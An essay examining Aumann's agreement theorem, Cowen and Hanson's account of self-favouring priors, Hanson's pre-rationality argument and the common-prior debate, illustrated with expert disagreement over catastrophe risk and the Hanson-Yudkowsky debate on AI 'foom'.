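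Cowen and Hanson also allow people to be partly irrational. A company may have many foolish employees, but a rational chief executive who controls its official statements can treat what they tell her as data and correct for their biases. Two such companies would not agree to disagree. Cowen and Hanson think the same holds for two people if part of each person's mind is clear-headed enough to suspect bias in the rest. It also holds for people who reason in different styles. A truth-seeker who doesn't know which style works best should want to average over several, so John has a reason to listen to Mary even if she knows nothing that he doesn't.

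John and Mary don't have to be certain of each other, either. Cowen and Hanson write that if each sees only a small chance that one of them is insincere or has misheard, their estimates can differ only by a proportionately small amount. As with the other approximate results, this limit means little when the risk itself is small.

### Why they blame self-favouring priors

Cowen and Hanson reject the simpler explanation that people are born with different priors on each subject they argue about, because people can form detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits of information in human DNA. Most of the content of a person's opinions must come from their surroundings, and much of that influence is accidental, such as their mood when they first encountered a subject, how somebody framed it for them and whatever else was on their mind.

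Accidents alone would not keep a disagreement going. If John realised that his view of the car came partly from his mood, he would expect Mary's view to have similar origins and would give the two views similar weight. To keep disagreeing, he has to believe he is better than Mary at resisting such influences. One inborn belief of this kind, which takes very little DNA to encode, can turn any number of accidents into lasting disagreements.

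There is independent evidence that people overrate themselves. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They also cite psychologists who found that people think they are better than others at overcoming undesirable influences on their beliefs, but are more influenced than they realise. A person who relied only on evidence about ability would defer to people who were demonstrably more able. Cowen and Hanson observe that, in practice, people dismiss opponents for being less clever or less informed but seldom defer to opponents who are cleverer or better informed.

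This evidence shows that self-flattery is common, but not how much of any particular disagreement comes from it. Professors who overrate their teaching may still disagree about pandemics because they have read different things. Cowen and Hanson call their explanation a working hypothesis and admit that some of the general facts it rests on may be wrong.

### Why it should not matter which person one is

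John's self-favouring prior is oddly consistent. He accepts that everyone favours their own reasoning, and that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary reasons better. Mary accepts that she would likewise have favoured John if she had been him. They therefore agree, correctly, about what each of them will believe.

Cowen and Hanson think the fault lies in how the prior treats the word "I". Ordinary facts, such as John's eyesight, Mary's intelligence and their knowledge of cars, are the same whoever states them. Philosophers call a fact indexical when it depends on who is speaking, like the fact that I am John. Indexical independence is the principle that, once we know enough ordinary facts, the indexical fact should not help us predict anything else about the world.

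Suppose a stranger reads a full file on the two witnesses and estimates from it that John is 60% likely to be right about the car. If the stranger then learns that he is John and has lost his memory, his estimate should stay at 60%, because nothing in the file has changed. John's prior breaks this rule because it favors whichever witness he happens to be.

There are exceptions. For example, a man with amnesia might know that he is very clever without knowing his name. If he then learned that he was John, he would also learn that John is clever. Cowen and Hanson accept this but think such cases can't serve as a model for a prior, because a prior describes what somebody would believe before having any such information.

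The principle also lets people use what they know about themselves. John may remember that he looked at the car for five seconds, or know that he has never cared which make it was. Mary cannot check these things, but John may still count them as evidence, as long as he remembers that Mary has similar private evidence about herself. As Cowen and Hanson themselves point out, it is hard to say in a real dispute where private evidence stops and a self-favouring prior begins, since a person who overrates himself will usually remember some success that seems to justify his high opinion of himself.

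### Does criticising bias commit anyone to a view about priors?

Hardly anyone has an opinion about which priors are rational, and Cowen and Hanson concede that most people would have to work hard to understand the question. So they infer people's standards from what people complain about. People complain about a school administrator who favours his own son for an award, a judge who hears a case he has an interest in, and a manager who picks himself to give an important sales presentation. Cowen and Hanson say the usual complaint is that such people sincerely hold self-serving beliefs without sufficient reason.

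Each complaint has a simpler explanation. The manager had evidence that some of his subordinates were better qualified, and he ignored it. The sociologists knew that only ten people can be in the top ten. We can condemn both for neglecting evidence without taking a view on what they should believe when they have no evidence. We can also want a judge to step aside because nobody can check his impartiality, even if we think he would probably be fair. So the step from everyday criticism to a standard for priors is the weakest in the argument.

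A weaker version of the charge still holds, because it doesn't depend on a theory of priors or of the word "I". Cowen and Hanson note that people also complain when somebody fails to change his mind in response to relevant information, and the finding that most people overrate their own judgment is relevant information. A person who uses that finding to discount his opponents' judgment but not his own breaks a standard about evidence that nearly everyone claims to hold.

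But it also implies that fewer people are dishonest. Someone who has compared their past forecasts with other people's and found their own more accurate has a reason to trust their judgment on similar questions. A superforecaster may have such a reason when predicting next year's elections, but nobody has one when predicting extinction by 2100, so each side has to argue from its success at something else.

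### Lying and ignorance of the theorem

Cowen and Hanson dismiss lying as an explanation for disagreement in one paragraph. They argue that people usually have a strong impression that they are not lying, and that it is hard to see how they could be mistaken. This is convincing for outright lies but less so for exaggeration, which they admit is common in debate. An expert who believes the risk is 3% but says 10% in public, because he thinks the public is complacent, may feel honest. His opponents cannot take his figure as a summary of what he knows, so they may be right not to move towards it.

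Cowen and Hanson also consider whether people disagree only because they have never heard of the theorem. If so, telling people about it should end most disagreements. They report that people who learn the theory keep disagreeing as before, and that it seems hard to find two of them without many lasting disagreements about facts. Aaronson, for example, mentions in *The Communication Cost of Agreement* that he doesn't agree with everything Hanson says, and calls this extremely puzzling.

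Somebody can understand the theorem, however, and still think that it doesn't apply. He may believe that rational people can have different priors, or that his opponent's stubbornness isn't informative because the opponent doesn't reason well enough. He would then keep disagreeing without breaking any standard he accepts.

Cowen and Hanson think that academics who accept that disagreement is irrational, and disagree anyway, have faced the issue and chosen something other than truth. Many academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest, destroy their identity or risk paralysing self-doubt. Some of these answers suggest that people value their opinions for reasons other than accuracy. But an academic who says it would feel dishonest to disagree less may simply mean that he would have to state a figure he doesn't believe. He can accept that at least one party must be wrong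 without knowing which one it is, or how far he should change his own view.

### How many people could be meta-rational

Cowen and Hanson call a person meta-rational if he honestly seeks the truth, forms his opinions as if he understood the theory of disagreement, and keeps to the standards that most people uphold, including the one against self-favouring priors. Two such people who recognised each other would have no dishonest disagreements. If only one existed, nobody would notice, because he would have no other meta-rational person to agree with. Cowen and Hanson therefore ask how many there could be before people noticed pairs of them agreeing.

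Let there be N people, a fraction f of them meta-rational, and let each have C conversations with random others that last long enough for two meta-rational people to recognise each other. Every conversation involves two people, so there are CN/2 conversations in all. The chance that both people in a given conversation are meta-rational is f². The expected number of agreeing pairs is therefore

f² × C × N / 2

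If two billion people each have 100 long conversations, and one person in 10,000 is meta-rational, then a thousand of the resulting 100 billion conversations would be between two meta-rational people, who would agree. If two million academics each have 1,000 long conversations, the same proportion of meta-rational people would produce ten such pairs. Cowen and Hanson say they know of no such pairs, except for some relationships between cult leaders or idols and their followers, which have an obvious alternative explanation. They conclude that only a tiny fraction of people can be meta-rational, unless meta-rational people cannot recognise one another.

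Cowen and Hanson know of no such agreeing pairs, which is unsurprising even if one person in 10,000 is meta-rational. A thousand pairs contain at most 2,000 people, or one in a million, so somebody with 1,000 acquaintances would have about one chance in a thousand of knowing even one of them. The lack of known pairs is better evidence against larger fractions. If one person in a hundred were meta-rational, about six people in every thousand would belong to an agreeing pair, and most of us would have met some. Cowen and Hanson add that meta-rational people who preferred each other's company would form many more pairs than random meetings produce, which would further limit how common such people could be.

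A more serious difficulty is recognizing who is meta-rational. Cowen and Hanson think people would reveal this in conversation, because a meta-rational person's successive estimates would go up and down unpredictably, while an ordinary person's would stay on his own side of the disagreement. But most conversations contain no numerical estimates, and three or four are too few to distinguish an unpredictable sequence from a stubborn one. The limits Aaronson proved on the length of a conversation don't settle this, since they apply to people who share a prior and already know how the other reasons. A meta-rational person who takes his partner for an ordinary stubborn one has good reason to discount what he hears, and will then look stubborn himself.

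A meta-rational pair might go unnoticed, because even they may disagree honestly about values and some questions of fact. An acquaintance who heard them arguing would have to work out whether they disagreed because of a belief about themselves.

Cowen and Hanson use the count mainly as a warning. If so few people are meta-rational, and they are unlikely to have a private sign of it, then nobody has much reason to be confident that he is one of them. Cowen and Hanson advise a truth-seeker to ask how sure he can be that he is thinking more clearly at that moment than the person he disagrees with. This advice is useful even if the true fraction is unknown. They admit that they have no general recipe for following it. One cannot agree with everybody, since other people disagree among themselves, and there are many ways to define a middle opinion.

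### The disagreements that Cowen and Hanson accept as honest

Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty applies to disagreements that depend on a person's faith in his own superiority. They say explicitly that two meta-rational people could honestly disagree about values, and about facts where their genes gave them different attitudes to the subject itself. Unlike a prior belief that one reasons better than the other person, a prior belief that large changes usually come slowly doesn't favour the person who holds it, so two people who differ about it can each regard the other as just as clever and sincere.

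This exception is important for disputes about catastrophe. The two groups in the 2023 project on AI started from different general observations about the world. If that difference explains most of the gap between their estimates, their disagreement could be entirely honest in Cowen and Hanson's sense, however wide the gap is.

Cowen and Hanson seem to think the exception is narrow, since DNA cannot contain an opinion on every topic. But that argument works only against detailed opinions. A single belief about one's own reasoning can produce disputes on many topics, and so could a few general attitudes to the world. Someone whose temperament is to expect trouble, or to distrust long chains of theory, would take a predictable side in arguments about pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Cowen and Hanson accept that some general attitudes are partly genetic. Their conclusion about typical disagreements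 requires self-favouring priors to cause more disagreements than these attitudes do, but they don't show this.

In practice the two kinds of prior can support each other. A sceptic who meets an equally able person with the opposite temperament needs a reason to trust his own temperament more. If his only reason is that it is his, he is favouring himself after all. In *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, Hanson (2006) makes this objection to differing priors in general. He uses what he calls pre-priors, a person's beliefs about how he and others came to have their priors.

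### Two people who know the theorem and still disagree

Hanson himself has a long-running disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who knows the theorem well and used to write for the same blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that they argued at length on the blog in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and that Hanson wrote about the subject again in 2014.

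The dispute is about whether one AI could suddenly become powerful enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky expects what he calls "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* defines this as a rapid, localised increase in an AI's intelligence through self-improvement, and quotes him as expecting it to take weeks or hours. He thinks that by default such an AI would not share human values, and would be powerful enough for that to be fatal. Hanson thinks this is possible but unlikely. He expects many teams to improve AI through many small innovations, without any team getting far ahead. He also expects AIs to preserve property rights because they would need them to keep the peace among themselves, and thinks this would protect humans too.

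In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky complained that researchers keep looking for ways to build a mind without understanding how minds work. He argued that problems in other sciences became much easier once somebody had the right insight. Hanson commented that some systems are just a mass of details that one has to master, and asked how often large insights occur and how many AI would need. Both men came to regard this question as central to their disagreement.

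Yudkowsky and Hanson explain their disagreement differently. Yudkowsky thinks the hard part is for each person to find out why he believes what he does. He describes exhausting himself on a walk by asking what he thought he knew about the role of insight in AI, and how he knew it. He could not see how Hanson could have done that work for him. He guessed that Hanson treats AIs as sealed boxes that behave like cheap humans, while he himself looks at what happens when somebody opens the box and redesigns the contents.

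Hanson puts more weight on the choice of comparison. He compares the arrival of advanced AI with that of humans, farming and industry, and trusts the concepts that economists have tested on real cases of growth. Yudkowsky compares it with the beginning of natural selection and the arrival of human minds. But Hanson also asked what Yudkowsky knew that most AI researchers and economists did not, and why he couldn't tell them. He came close to accusing Yudkowsky of a self-favouring belief when he added that the scenario flattered would-be Einsteins, since it would make people with deep insights more valuable than ever.

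#### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

In *The Modesty Argument*, Yudkowsky argues against the rule that two people who still disagree after exchanging their reasons should each move towards the other until they agree. He attributes something like this rule to Hanson. His main objection is that perfect reasoners agree only as a by-product of being accurate. Five accurate maps of a city will match, but someone who draws five matching maps at home with the curtains closed learns nothing about the city.

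Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics behind one argument for compromise, which is that two people who average their probabilities reduce their combined squared error. Suppose he is 99% sure of natural selection and a creationist gives it 1%. If natural selection is true, their squared errors are 0.0001 and about 0.98. If both move to 50%, each has an error of 0.25, so the total falls from about 0.98 to 0.5. But all of the gain goes to the creationist, while Yudkowsky's error becomes 2,500 times as large, so he would regard the deal as generosity on his part. Advocates of modesty reply that neither man can be sure which of them is wrong, so both should want the deal, but Yudkowsky answers that he does know.

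Yudkowsky gives other cases to show that someone who is right can know it, even if someone who is wrong would make the same claim. A dreamer may be convinced that he is awake, but this gives a person who is awake no reason to doubt it. The first truly superintelligent machine would have to consider that nearly everyone who ever believed himself superintelligent was mentally ill, but it should still trust its detailed knowledge of its own workings. In a real case, a customer of the phone company Verizon argued through five levels of customer support that 0.002 cents is not the same as 0.002 dollars, and everyone he spoke to told him he was wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't think the customer should have doubted his arithmetic.

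Hanson replied in the comments that he could criticise a disagreement without having an exact rule for resolving it. If somebody gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and its denial 0.9, we know that they have made a mistake, even if we can't say which figure is wrong. He accepted that one side is sometimes obviously right, but asked how people can tell when they are in such a case. The impression of being obviously right is very unreliable, because people have it far too often. He concluded that we should rely on it less often than we are inclined to, until we find a reason to think that we make this mistake less than others. He added that the Verizon story was selected, and that the company is probably right in most disputes of this kind.

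Hanson's reply is stronger when a question is hard to check. The Verizon customer could prove his point to any outsider with simple arithmetic, but no similar proof is available for whether AI will advance by a few large insights or many small ones. Yet Yudkowsky is right that moving to the middle is no substitute for finding out who has the better evidence, and the theorem doesn't recommend moving to the middle. He admits that he cannot fully explain when modesty is right. He uses his own judgment case by case, knowing that it may be biased in his favour, because he thinks always being modest would be much worse.

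#### Disagreement about who is discounting enough

In 2008 Yudkowsky described how two people who trust each other fairly well can still get stuck. In a version of his example with the arithmetic tidied up, John and Mary have separate evidence about how a fair coin landed. John thinks his evidence favours heads by 40 to 1, but he knows he can be overconfident, so he cuts this to 4 to 1 and announces an 80% chance of heads. Mary thinks he should have cut it to 2 to 1. She announces 25% for heads, or odds of 1 to 3, from which John can work out that her own evidence must favour tails by 6 to 1. If he still believes his 4 to 1, his new odds for heads are 4 to 6, or 40%, while Mary stays at 25%.

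John and Mary now agree about Mary's evidence and disagree only about how much John should distrust himself. John knows his own mind better than Mary does, but he also has more reason to overrate it. Yudkowsky thinks that at this point real arguments turn into "psychoanalysis and noise". In practice, people go back to the subject and try to show that they have already understood the other side.

He lists three excuses for continuing to disagree: the other person has clearly flawed arguments, clearly hasn't taken in one's own, or clearly trusts their own judgment too much. He also points out that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson answered that the excuses undermine themselves if both people keep disagreeing only when the other is clearly at fault. If Mary follows this rule, her continued disagreement with John is evidence that he is at fault, so he should back down. To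 go on disagreeing, John needs to believe that Mary doesn't follow the rule, or that she doesn't think he does.

The two men also disagree about how to judge other people. In the comments on *The Rhythm of Disagreement*, Hanson describes a tribal pattern in which Yudkowsky thinks less of people who disagree with him on topics he is committed to, instead of doubting his own view. Yudkowsky asks how he should choose whom to trust, if not by how well they handle other questions. He grants that this method is "incestuous", since he has to mark their answers himself, but asks what would work better. For subjects like creationism, Hanson usually suggests taking the rough middle of expert opinion, though he concedes that it is hard to say who the right experts are. He and Yudkowsky also could not agree on what senior AI researchers thought. Hanson claimed at Jane Street that most of them shared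 his view, and Yudkowsky asked to see the poll.

The Jane Street audience became less certain during the debate. According to the moderator's tally, which he called highly unscientific, 45 people supported Yudkowsky's side of the motion beforehand and 40 opposed it. Afterwards 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, and many more were undecided. Hanson told the audience they should be undecided, but he and Yudkowsky both finished by defending their original positions. This difference is what we would expect if people trust their own reasoning too much, but the audience also started with much less evidence of its own.

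*Robin Hanson Asks Why Not Wait on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson again explains his reasoning and asks others to show him what he is missing. Neither he nor Yudkowsky hides the cause of their dispute in the way that Cowen and Hanson think most people do. Yudkowsky openly accepts that he may be favouring himself, and would be dishonest in Cowen and Hanson's sense only if he condemned others for doing the same.

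Most of what Hanson and Yudkowsky say about AI concerns the subject rather than themselves. Hanson studied economics and Yudkowsky thought for years about how minds work, and each gives most weight to comparisons from his own field. This is partly because each has knowledge that is hard to pass on in a few months of blog posts. The rest may be due to different priors about the world, which Cowen and Hanson allow, or to the habit of thinking highly of one's own profession, which they consider a form of self-flattery.

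## Whether rational people may start from different priors

Aumann's proof works only if both people reason from the same prior. Economists call this the common prior assumption, and it means that people with the same information would hold the same probabilities. Two experts who have shared everything they know can be rational and honest and still hold probabilities that differ a hundredfold, unless rationality requires a common prior. If it does, any remaining disagreement means that at least one of them is not rational.

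### What different priors do to a conversation

In the example with nine states, Ann and Bob took turns announcing their estimates and ended in agreement because both thought the states equally likely. In a variant, Bob gives state 3 three times the weight of any other state, and each knows the other's prior. Everything else stays the same. The claim is true in states 3 and 4, the true state is 1, Ann knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

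| Announcement | States it rules out | States still publicly possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 2/3 | 5 and 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 3/5 | none | 1 to 3 |

Bob starts at 2/3 because states 3 and 4 have four of the six units of weight in his cell. Once Ann has ruled out state 4, state 3 has three of the remaining five, so he moves to 3/5. Both now know that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and they have the same information. Ann would say 1/3 and Bob would say 3/5 in each of those three states, so neither can learn anything from further announcements.

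The conversation narrowed the gap from 33 percentage points to 27, but Ann and Bob also disagree about how strong their shared evidence is. Learning that the state is 1, 2 or 3 multiplies Ann's odds by 1.75 and Bob's by about 2.6, because Bob thought that if the claim was true, the state was probably 3 and not 4. His odds were twice hers before either had any information, and they end up three times hers.

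### The case for a common prior

Aumann credits the main argument to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If they also reason in the same way, any difference in their probabilities must come from something irrelevant to the question. According to Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Harsanyi also thought that rules could pick out the right starting probabilities. One such rule is to treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Ann's prior follows this rule and Bob's doesn't. The rule is much harder to apply to extinction, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and there is no agreed list of them.

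Aumann notes that organisations sometimes ask experts to revise their estimates over several rounds until they converge. He argues that this makes sense if the experts are indirectly exchanging information, but not if they were born with different priors. Anyone who runs such an exercise hoping for full agreement is assuming something close to a common prior.

The assumption that rational people share a prior looks less strict given how much its defenders count as information. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, counts experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. Almost any two people then have different information, so observed disagreement hardly ever conflicts with the assumption. But this makes the assumption less useful for judging experts, who cannot pass on their upbringing in eight weeks of debate. It is also odd to call a gene for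 pessimism information about pandemics unless people are more likely to have the gene when pandemics are more likely.

### The replies of Morris and Gul

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have personal tastes but not personal probabilities. The standard theory of choice, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both separately for each person. Hédoin reports that Morris found most defences of the common prior to be pragmatic. Economists feared that without it they could explain any behaviour by choosing suitable priors. But they can already do that by choosing suitable tastes, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in arguing that models with different priors still rule some things out.

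Morris thought the most compelling argument against the common prior assumption came from Aumann's own theorem. If a common prior made public disagreement impossible, the assumption could not explain why apparently rational people disagree publicly all the time. Lederman's counterexamples weaken this argument, since the people in them share a prior and still disagree openly.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Faruk Gul (1998) questions what the common prior assumption means and distinguishes two readings of the model. On the first, there really was an earlier time when people had priors and had not yet received any information. Gul argues that this reading is not Bayesian, and Bayesian theory doesn't say why everyone's beliefs at that time should have matched. On the second, the model describes only what people believe now, about the world and about each other. There was no earlier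 time, and the prior is just notation. The second reading fits experts on nuclear war better, since none of them remembers having an opinion about it before knowing anything.

Aumann replied in the same year. As Hédoin explains, Aumann proved that if people with the same information always assign the same probabilities, and they update by the rules of probability, then they have a common prior. The earlier stage at which they hold this prior can be hypothetical, and Aumann points out that arguments from axioms often depend on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". Hédoin objects that the condition about people with the same information restates the common prior assumption, so the proof will persuade only those who already accept it. Aumann also wrote that there was no evidence, or even argument, that people could have different priors and all know it. Hédoin finds this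 surprising, and suggests sports betting as a case where people with the same information disagree.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, give a better answer to Gul's question about meaning. In an example they take from Gul, Ruth knows whether it is raining and Sam doesn't. Sam's probability for rain is either 40% or 50%, and Ruth thinks the two values are equally likely whether or not it is raining. All of this is common knowledge. If they shared a prior, Sam would have to be more likely to be at 50% when it is raining than when it is dry, and Ruth thinks he isn't. Yet they don't openly disagree about the probability of any event.

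Bonanno and Nehring found a quantity on which Ruth and Sam do openly disagree. Put in terms of money, it is a ticket with these payments:

| | Sam at 40% | Sam at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0p | 22p |
| Dry | 20p | 2p |

Ruth always values the ticket at 11p, because she gives equal weight to the two payments in whichever row applies. Sam always values it at 12p. If he buys it from her for 11.5p, both expect to profit. Bonanno and Nehring prove that two people's beliefs fit a common prior, in a weak sense that they define, exactly when the two don't openly disagree about any such quantity. So the assumption of a common prior does limit what people can believe now, but the proof doesn't show that rational people have to satisfy it.

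### Hanson's argument from the origin of priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) considers whether a prior's origin affects whether it is rational to hold. Suppose a man is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that he believes this only because an experimenter altered his brain. It seems irrational for him to keep believing it. Hanson suggests that it may be just as irrational to be more optimistic than one's sister because of genes inherited by chance.

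Standard models cannot express this thought, because in them each person has the same prior in every possible state. Hanson therefore builds a larger model in which each possibility specifies both the state of the world and which prior each person received. A person's pre-prior is a probability distribution over these combined possibilities. It describes what he would consider reasonable to believe before finding out which prior he got. Hanson then requires the pre-prior and the prior to fit together. For two people, the condition on the first is

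q₁(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here q₁ is the first person's pre-prior, p₁ and p₂ are the priors that the two people received, and E is any event. If the first person updates his pre-prior on the fact that they received these priors, he must get the same probability for E that his own prior gives. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality, and it has three consequences.

1. Only p₁ appears on the right-hand side. So once the first person has taken his own prior into account, the other person's prior tells him nothing more about E.
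2. His own prior does tell him something. He has to believe that he would have received a prior more favourable to E only in circumstances where E was more likely.
3. Suppose he thinks E would be just as likely if the two of them had received each other's priors. The left-hand side is then the same after the swap, so the right-hand side must be too, and the two priors give E the same probability.

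A coin toss shows how strange the alternative is. Suppose a fair coin landed heads, giving Anna a prior of 20% for a catastrophe and Ben a prior of 0.12%, and tails would have swapped them. To meet Hanson's condition, Anna's pre-prior must give the catastrophe a 20% chance after heads and a 0.12% chance after tails. She must therefore believe that, if a catastrophe is coming, the coin had a 99.4% chance of landing heads. By the same arithmetic, Ben must believe that it had a 99.4% chance of landing tails. If they both accept that the coin had nothing to do with the catastrophe, they cannot keep different priors and still meet Hanson's condition.

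Hanson allows people to have different pre-priors. Anna and Ben can both meet the condition if they disagree about the coin, which is why he says that different priors require a dispute about origins. If they had the same pre-prior, they would have the same prior, because both priors would equal the same quantity on the left-hand side.

Hanson thinks that the usual accounts of where real priors come from describe processes as impartial as a coin toss. The rules of inheritance are the same for all siblings, and nobody is more likely to inherit a gene for optimism in a world where optimism is justified. An attitude that the whole species inherits may be acceptable, but it cannot explain why members of the species differ. If children pick up their outlook from adults, some may be better than others at learning from what they see, but then they differ in information and not in priors. In a later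 blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson says that a person with an uncommon prior needs to believe "my prior had special origins".

### An expert who learns where her outlook came from

Consider an expert who gives AI catastrophe a very low probability because she expects the world to change slowly. She learns that nearly everyone who trained in her department expects this, while nearly everyone from another department that offered her a place expects sudden change. She chose hers because it was closer to her parents. If Hanson is right, she can keep her outlook as a prior only if she thinks that someone in her position was more likely to have parents near that department in a world where change is slow, and she obviously doesn't think that.

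An expert might defend the outlook she learned in her department by saying that the department taught her facts, such as two centuries of figures on economic growth. She can show those facts to people from a different department. Or she might say that her department's methods have the better record of predictions. That would be a good reason to trust them, but her opponents would then have the same reason to adopt her outlook. If instead she says she picked the department because its outlook already seemed right to her, we can ask where that impression came from.

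Hanson's condition doesn't tell her which number to adopt. Suppose she and an opponent start at 0.12% and 20%, and both decide to give the two departments equal weight. She might take the simple average of the probabilities and get about 10%, while he might take the geometric mean of the odds and get about 1.7%. Their priors would be much closer but would still differ, and they would have to ask why they preferred different ways of averaging.

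### Whether anyone has a pre-prior

A pre-prior is counterfactual, as Hanson admits, because nobody has ever existed without beliefs before getting a prior. It is also unclear what a pre-prior could contain, since we learned everything we know about genes and universities using the priors we already had. Hanson answers that the condition can take this background knowledge as given on both sides, and that all his results still follow. This resolves the mathematical problem, but the condition still applies to beliefs that nobody ever held, which is close to what Gul said about the common prior.

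One can partly answer this by looking at what people believe now. The expert will say that if she had gone to the other department, the risk of catastrophe would still have been 0.12%, and she would have been wrong about it. The deeper problem is that Hanson's condition forbids this answer. It requires her to accept the figure of whichever prior she might have received, including the ones she thinks mistaken. If the condition covered only the prior she actually has, she could meet it without changing anything.

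So the argument depends on whether a person should defer to priors that she might have had but doesn't. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes this as treating the details of one's own creation like an update, and calls the idea "not clearly right". Every way of weighing evidence has some history that the person using it didn't choose. If she refused to rely on any method until she had justified its history, she would have nothing to reason with.

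But the man with the altered brain could make the same claim as the expert, that without the experiment he would have been wrong about fleas. Most of us would not accept this from him, so we need some reason to accept it from her other than her confidence in her own outlook. Hanson's argument seems strongest when a person can name the accident that gave her an outlook and can easily imagine having the opposite one. It is weaker against habits of reasoning that she would need to assess the argument at all. The question has had little scrutiny, and twelve years after the paper came out, Hanson counted 17 citations of it.

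### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers discuss much the same question without mentioning priors. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence supports only one fully rational attitude to a claim, and permissivism is the denial of that view. Lederman takes uniqueness from the philosopher Roger White and gives it a mathematical form, in which every fully rational person updates the same prior on the evidence. If this is true, rational people have a common prior. But people can also share a prior for reasons unrelated to rationality. Hédoin quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who calls common priors the product of a common culture. Lederman also mentions a more moderate view, that scientists with similar training have the same priors about their subject even if people in general do not.

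The best argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits estimates of both 20% and 0.12% for the risk of extinction, and an expert knows this. Nothing in the evidence then favours her estimate over the other, so she might as well have chosen by tossing a coin, which would be irrational.

Permissivists can answer that she never makes such a choice. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* cites the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield on the possibility that people have different standards of evidence. An expert who demands a lot from long theoretical arguments finds that the evidence supports 0.12%. By her standards 20% is a mistake, even if she admits that someone with other standards could reach it rationally. A defender of uniqueness will ask why she has those standards. She can reply that any reason she gave would also have to satisfy some standard,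 and that the same is true of any reason a defender of uniqueness gives.

Ordinary cases also favour permissivism. Jurors who have sincerely debated a verdict may still disagree, and so may scientists after decades of argument. Lederman writes that if people like these are not rational, it is unclear who is. He defends uniqueness by attributing such disagreements to Aumann's hidden conditions, but it would be a coincidence if those conditions explained most scientific disputes.

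Some defenders of uniqueness give up the idea that evidence always supports one exact probability. On a view that Lederman calls mushy uniqueness, it supports a set of probabilities, and a rational person's attitude consists of the whole set. The evidence on AI might support everything from 0.1% to 20%, for instance. Unlike permissivism, this view implies that the worried and the sceptical experts would both be making a mistake, because each has adopted only part of a range they should have adopted in full.

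Permissivism also doesn't justify every disagreement that comes from differing standards of evidence. Dorst points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions, it is irrational to become predictably polarised, whatever one's standards. A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If a student enrols in a department knowing that it will lower her probability to 0.12%, her probability should already be 0.12%. If it isn't, she doesn't regard the change as a response to evidence. Dorst believes that predictable polarisation can still be rational, but he has to reject the standard assumptions to say so.

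### Whether permissivism could stretch from 0.12% to 20%

It is easy to accept that two rational people could put a risk at 4% and 5%. It is harder to accept that they could differ as much as the medians of the two groups in the 2023 project on AI, where the odds differ by a factor of about 208. A permissivist might say that the evidence allows rational people to disagree somewhat, but not that much.

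This compromise is hard to maintain because small permissible differences multiply. Suppose an estimate depends on eight separate considerations, and rational people may differ by a factor of two over how strongly each one bears on the risk. If all eight differences go the same way, the odds will differ by a factor of 256. Or suppose a catastrophe happens only if all ten steps of an argument hold. Someone who gives each step a probability of 85%, given the ones before it, will put the risk at 20%, while someone who gives each step 51% will put it at 0.12%. Many people would allow rational experts to differ between 51% and 85% on a single speculative step.

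However, if the eight differences were independent and each equally likely to go either way, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time. When one expert gives the higher figure at every step, the cause is probably something general, such as trust in theoretical argument, a view about how fast the world changes, or a wish for one answer to be true. A permissivist can say that rational people may differ in just this kind of attitude. But a general attitude is easier to test than a figure for extinction, because it also applies to other subjects. For example, how well long theoretical arguments have held up in other fields is evidence about how far to trust the one about extinction.

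So permissivism need not be extreme to allow a gap of this size. But it cannot show that a particular gap came from permissible differences, and it gives an expert no reason to stop looking for evidence about the attitude that produces most of the gap.

### What talk conveys when priors differ

Ann and Bob could share all their information because each knew the other's prior. If Ann had thought that Bob regarded the nine states as equally likely, his 2/3 would have made no sense to her. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2012) examines what happens when people have different priors and cannot see each other's.

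In the model, people estimate an unknown number. Each starts with a prior guess, receives a private reading with some error, and truthfully announces a weighted average of the two. They then hear each other's announcements, revise, and announce again. In the simplest case, the prior guess and the reading are equally reliable, so the first announcement is halfway between them.

If Ann and Bob know each other's priors, they can share all their information by exchanging estimates once. Suppose Bob started from 2, gives his prior and his reading equal weight, and announces 3. Ann can work out that his reading was 4, and Bob can work out hers in the same way. They then have the same information, and their estimates differ by a third of the gap between their priors.

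If Ann doesn't know Bob's prior, and her own prior tells her nothing about it, she cannot tell whether a high estimate from him reflects a high reading or a high prior. She therefore moves less towards his estimate than she would if she knew his prior. Further rounds do not reveal the rest of what they know, because each can already calculate the other's next estimate from the first announcements.

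Sharing estimates can even cause people who agree to disagree. Sethi and Yildiz give an example in which two people have the same prior guess, 1, and the same reading, 1, so both announce 1. But the first comes from a group whose priors average 0, and the second from a group whose priors average 2. The first person assumes that the second started from about 2, and infers that a reading of about 0 brought her down to 1. He lowers his estimate to 0.8. She makes the opposite inference about him and raises hers to 1.2. Similarly, if a known sceptic and a known worrier both put the risk of a catastrophe at 5%, the sceptic might conclude that the worrier had seen something reassuring, and the worrier that the sceptic had seen something alarming.

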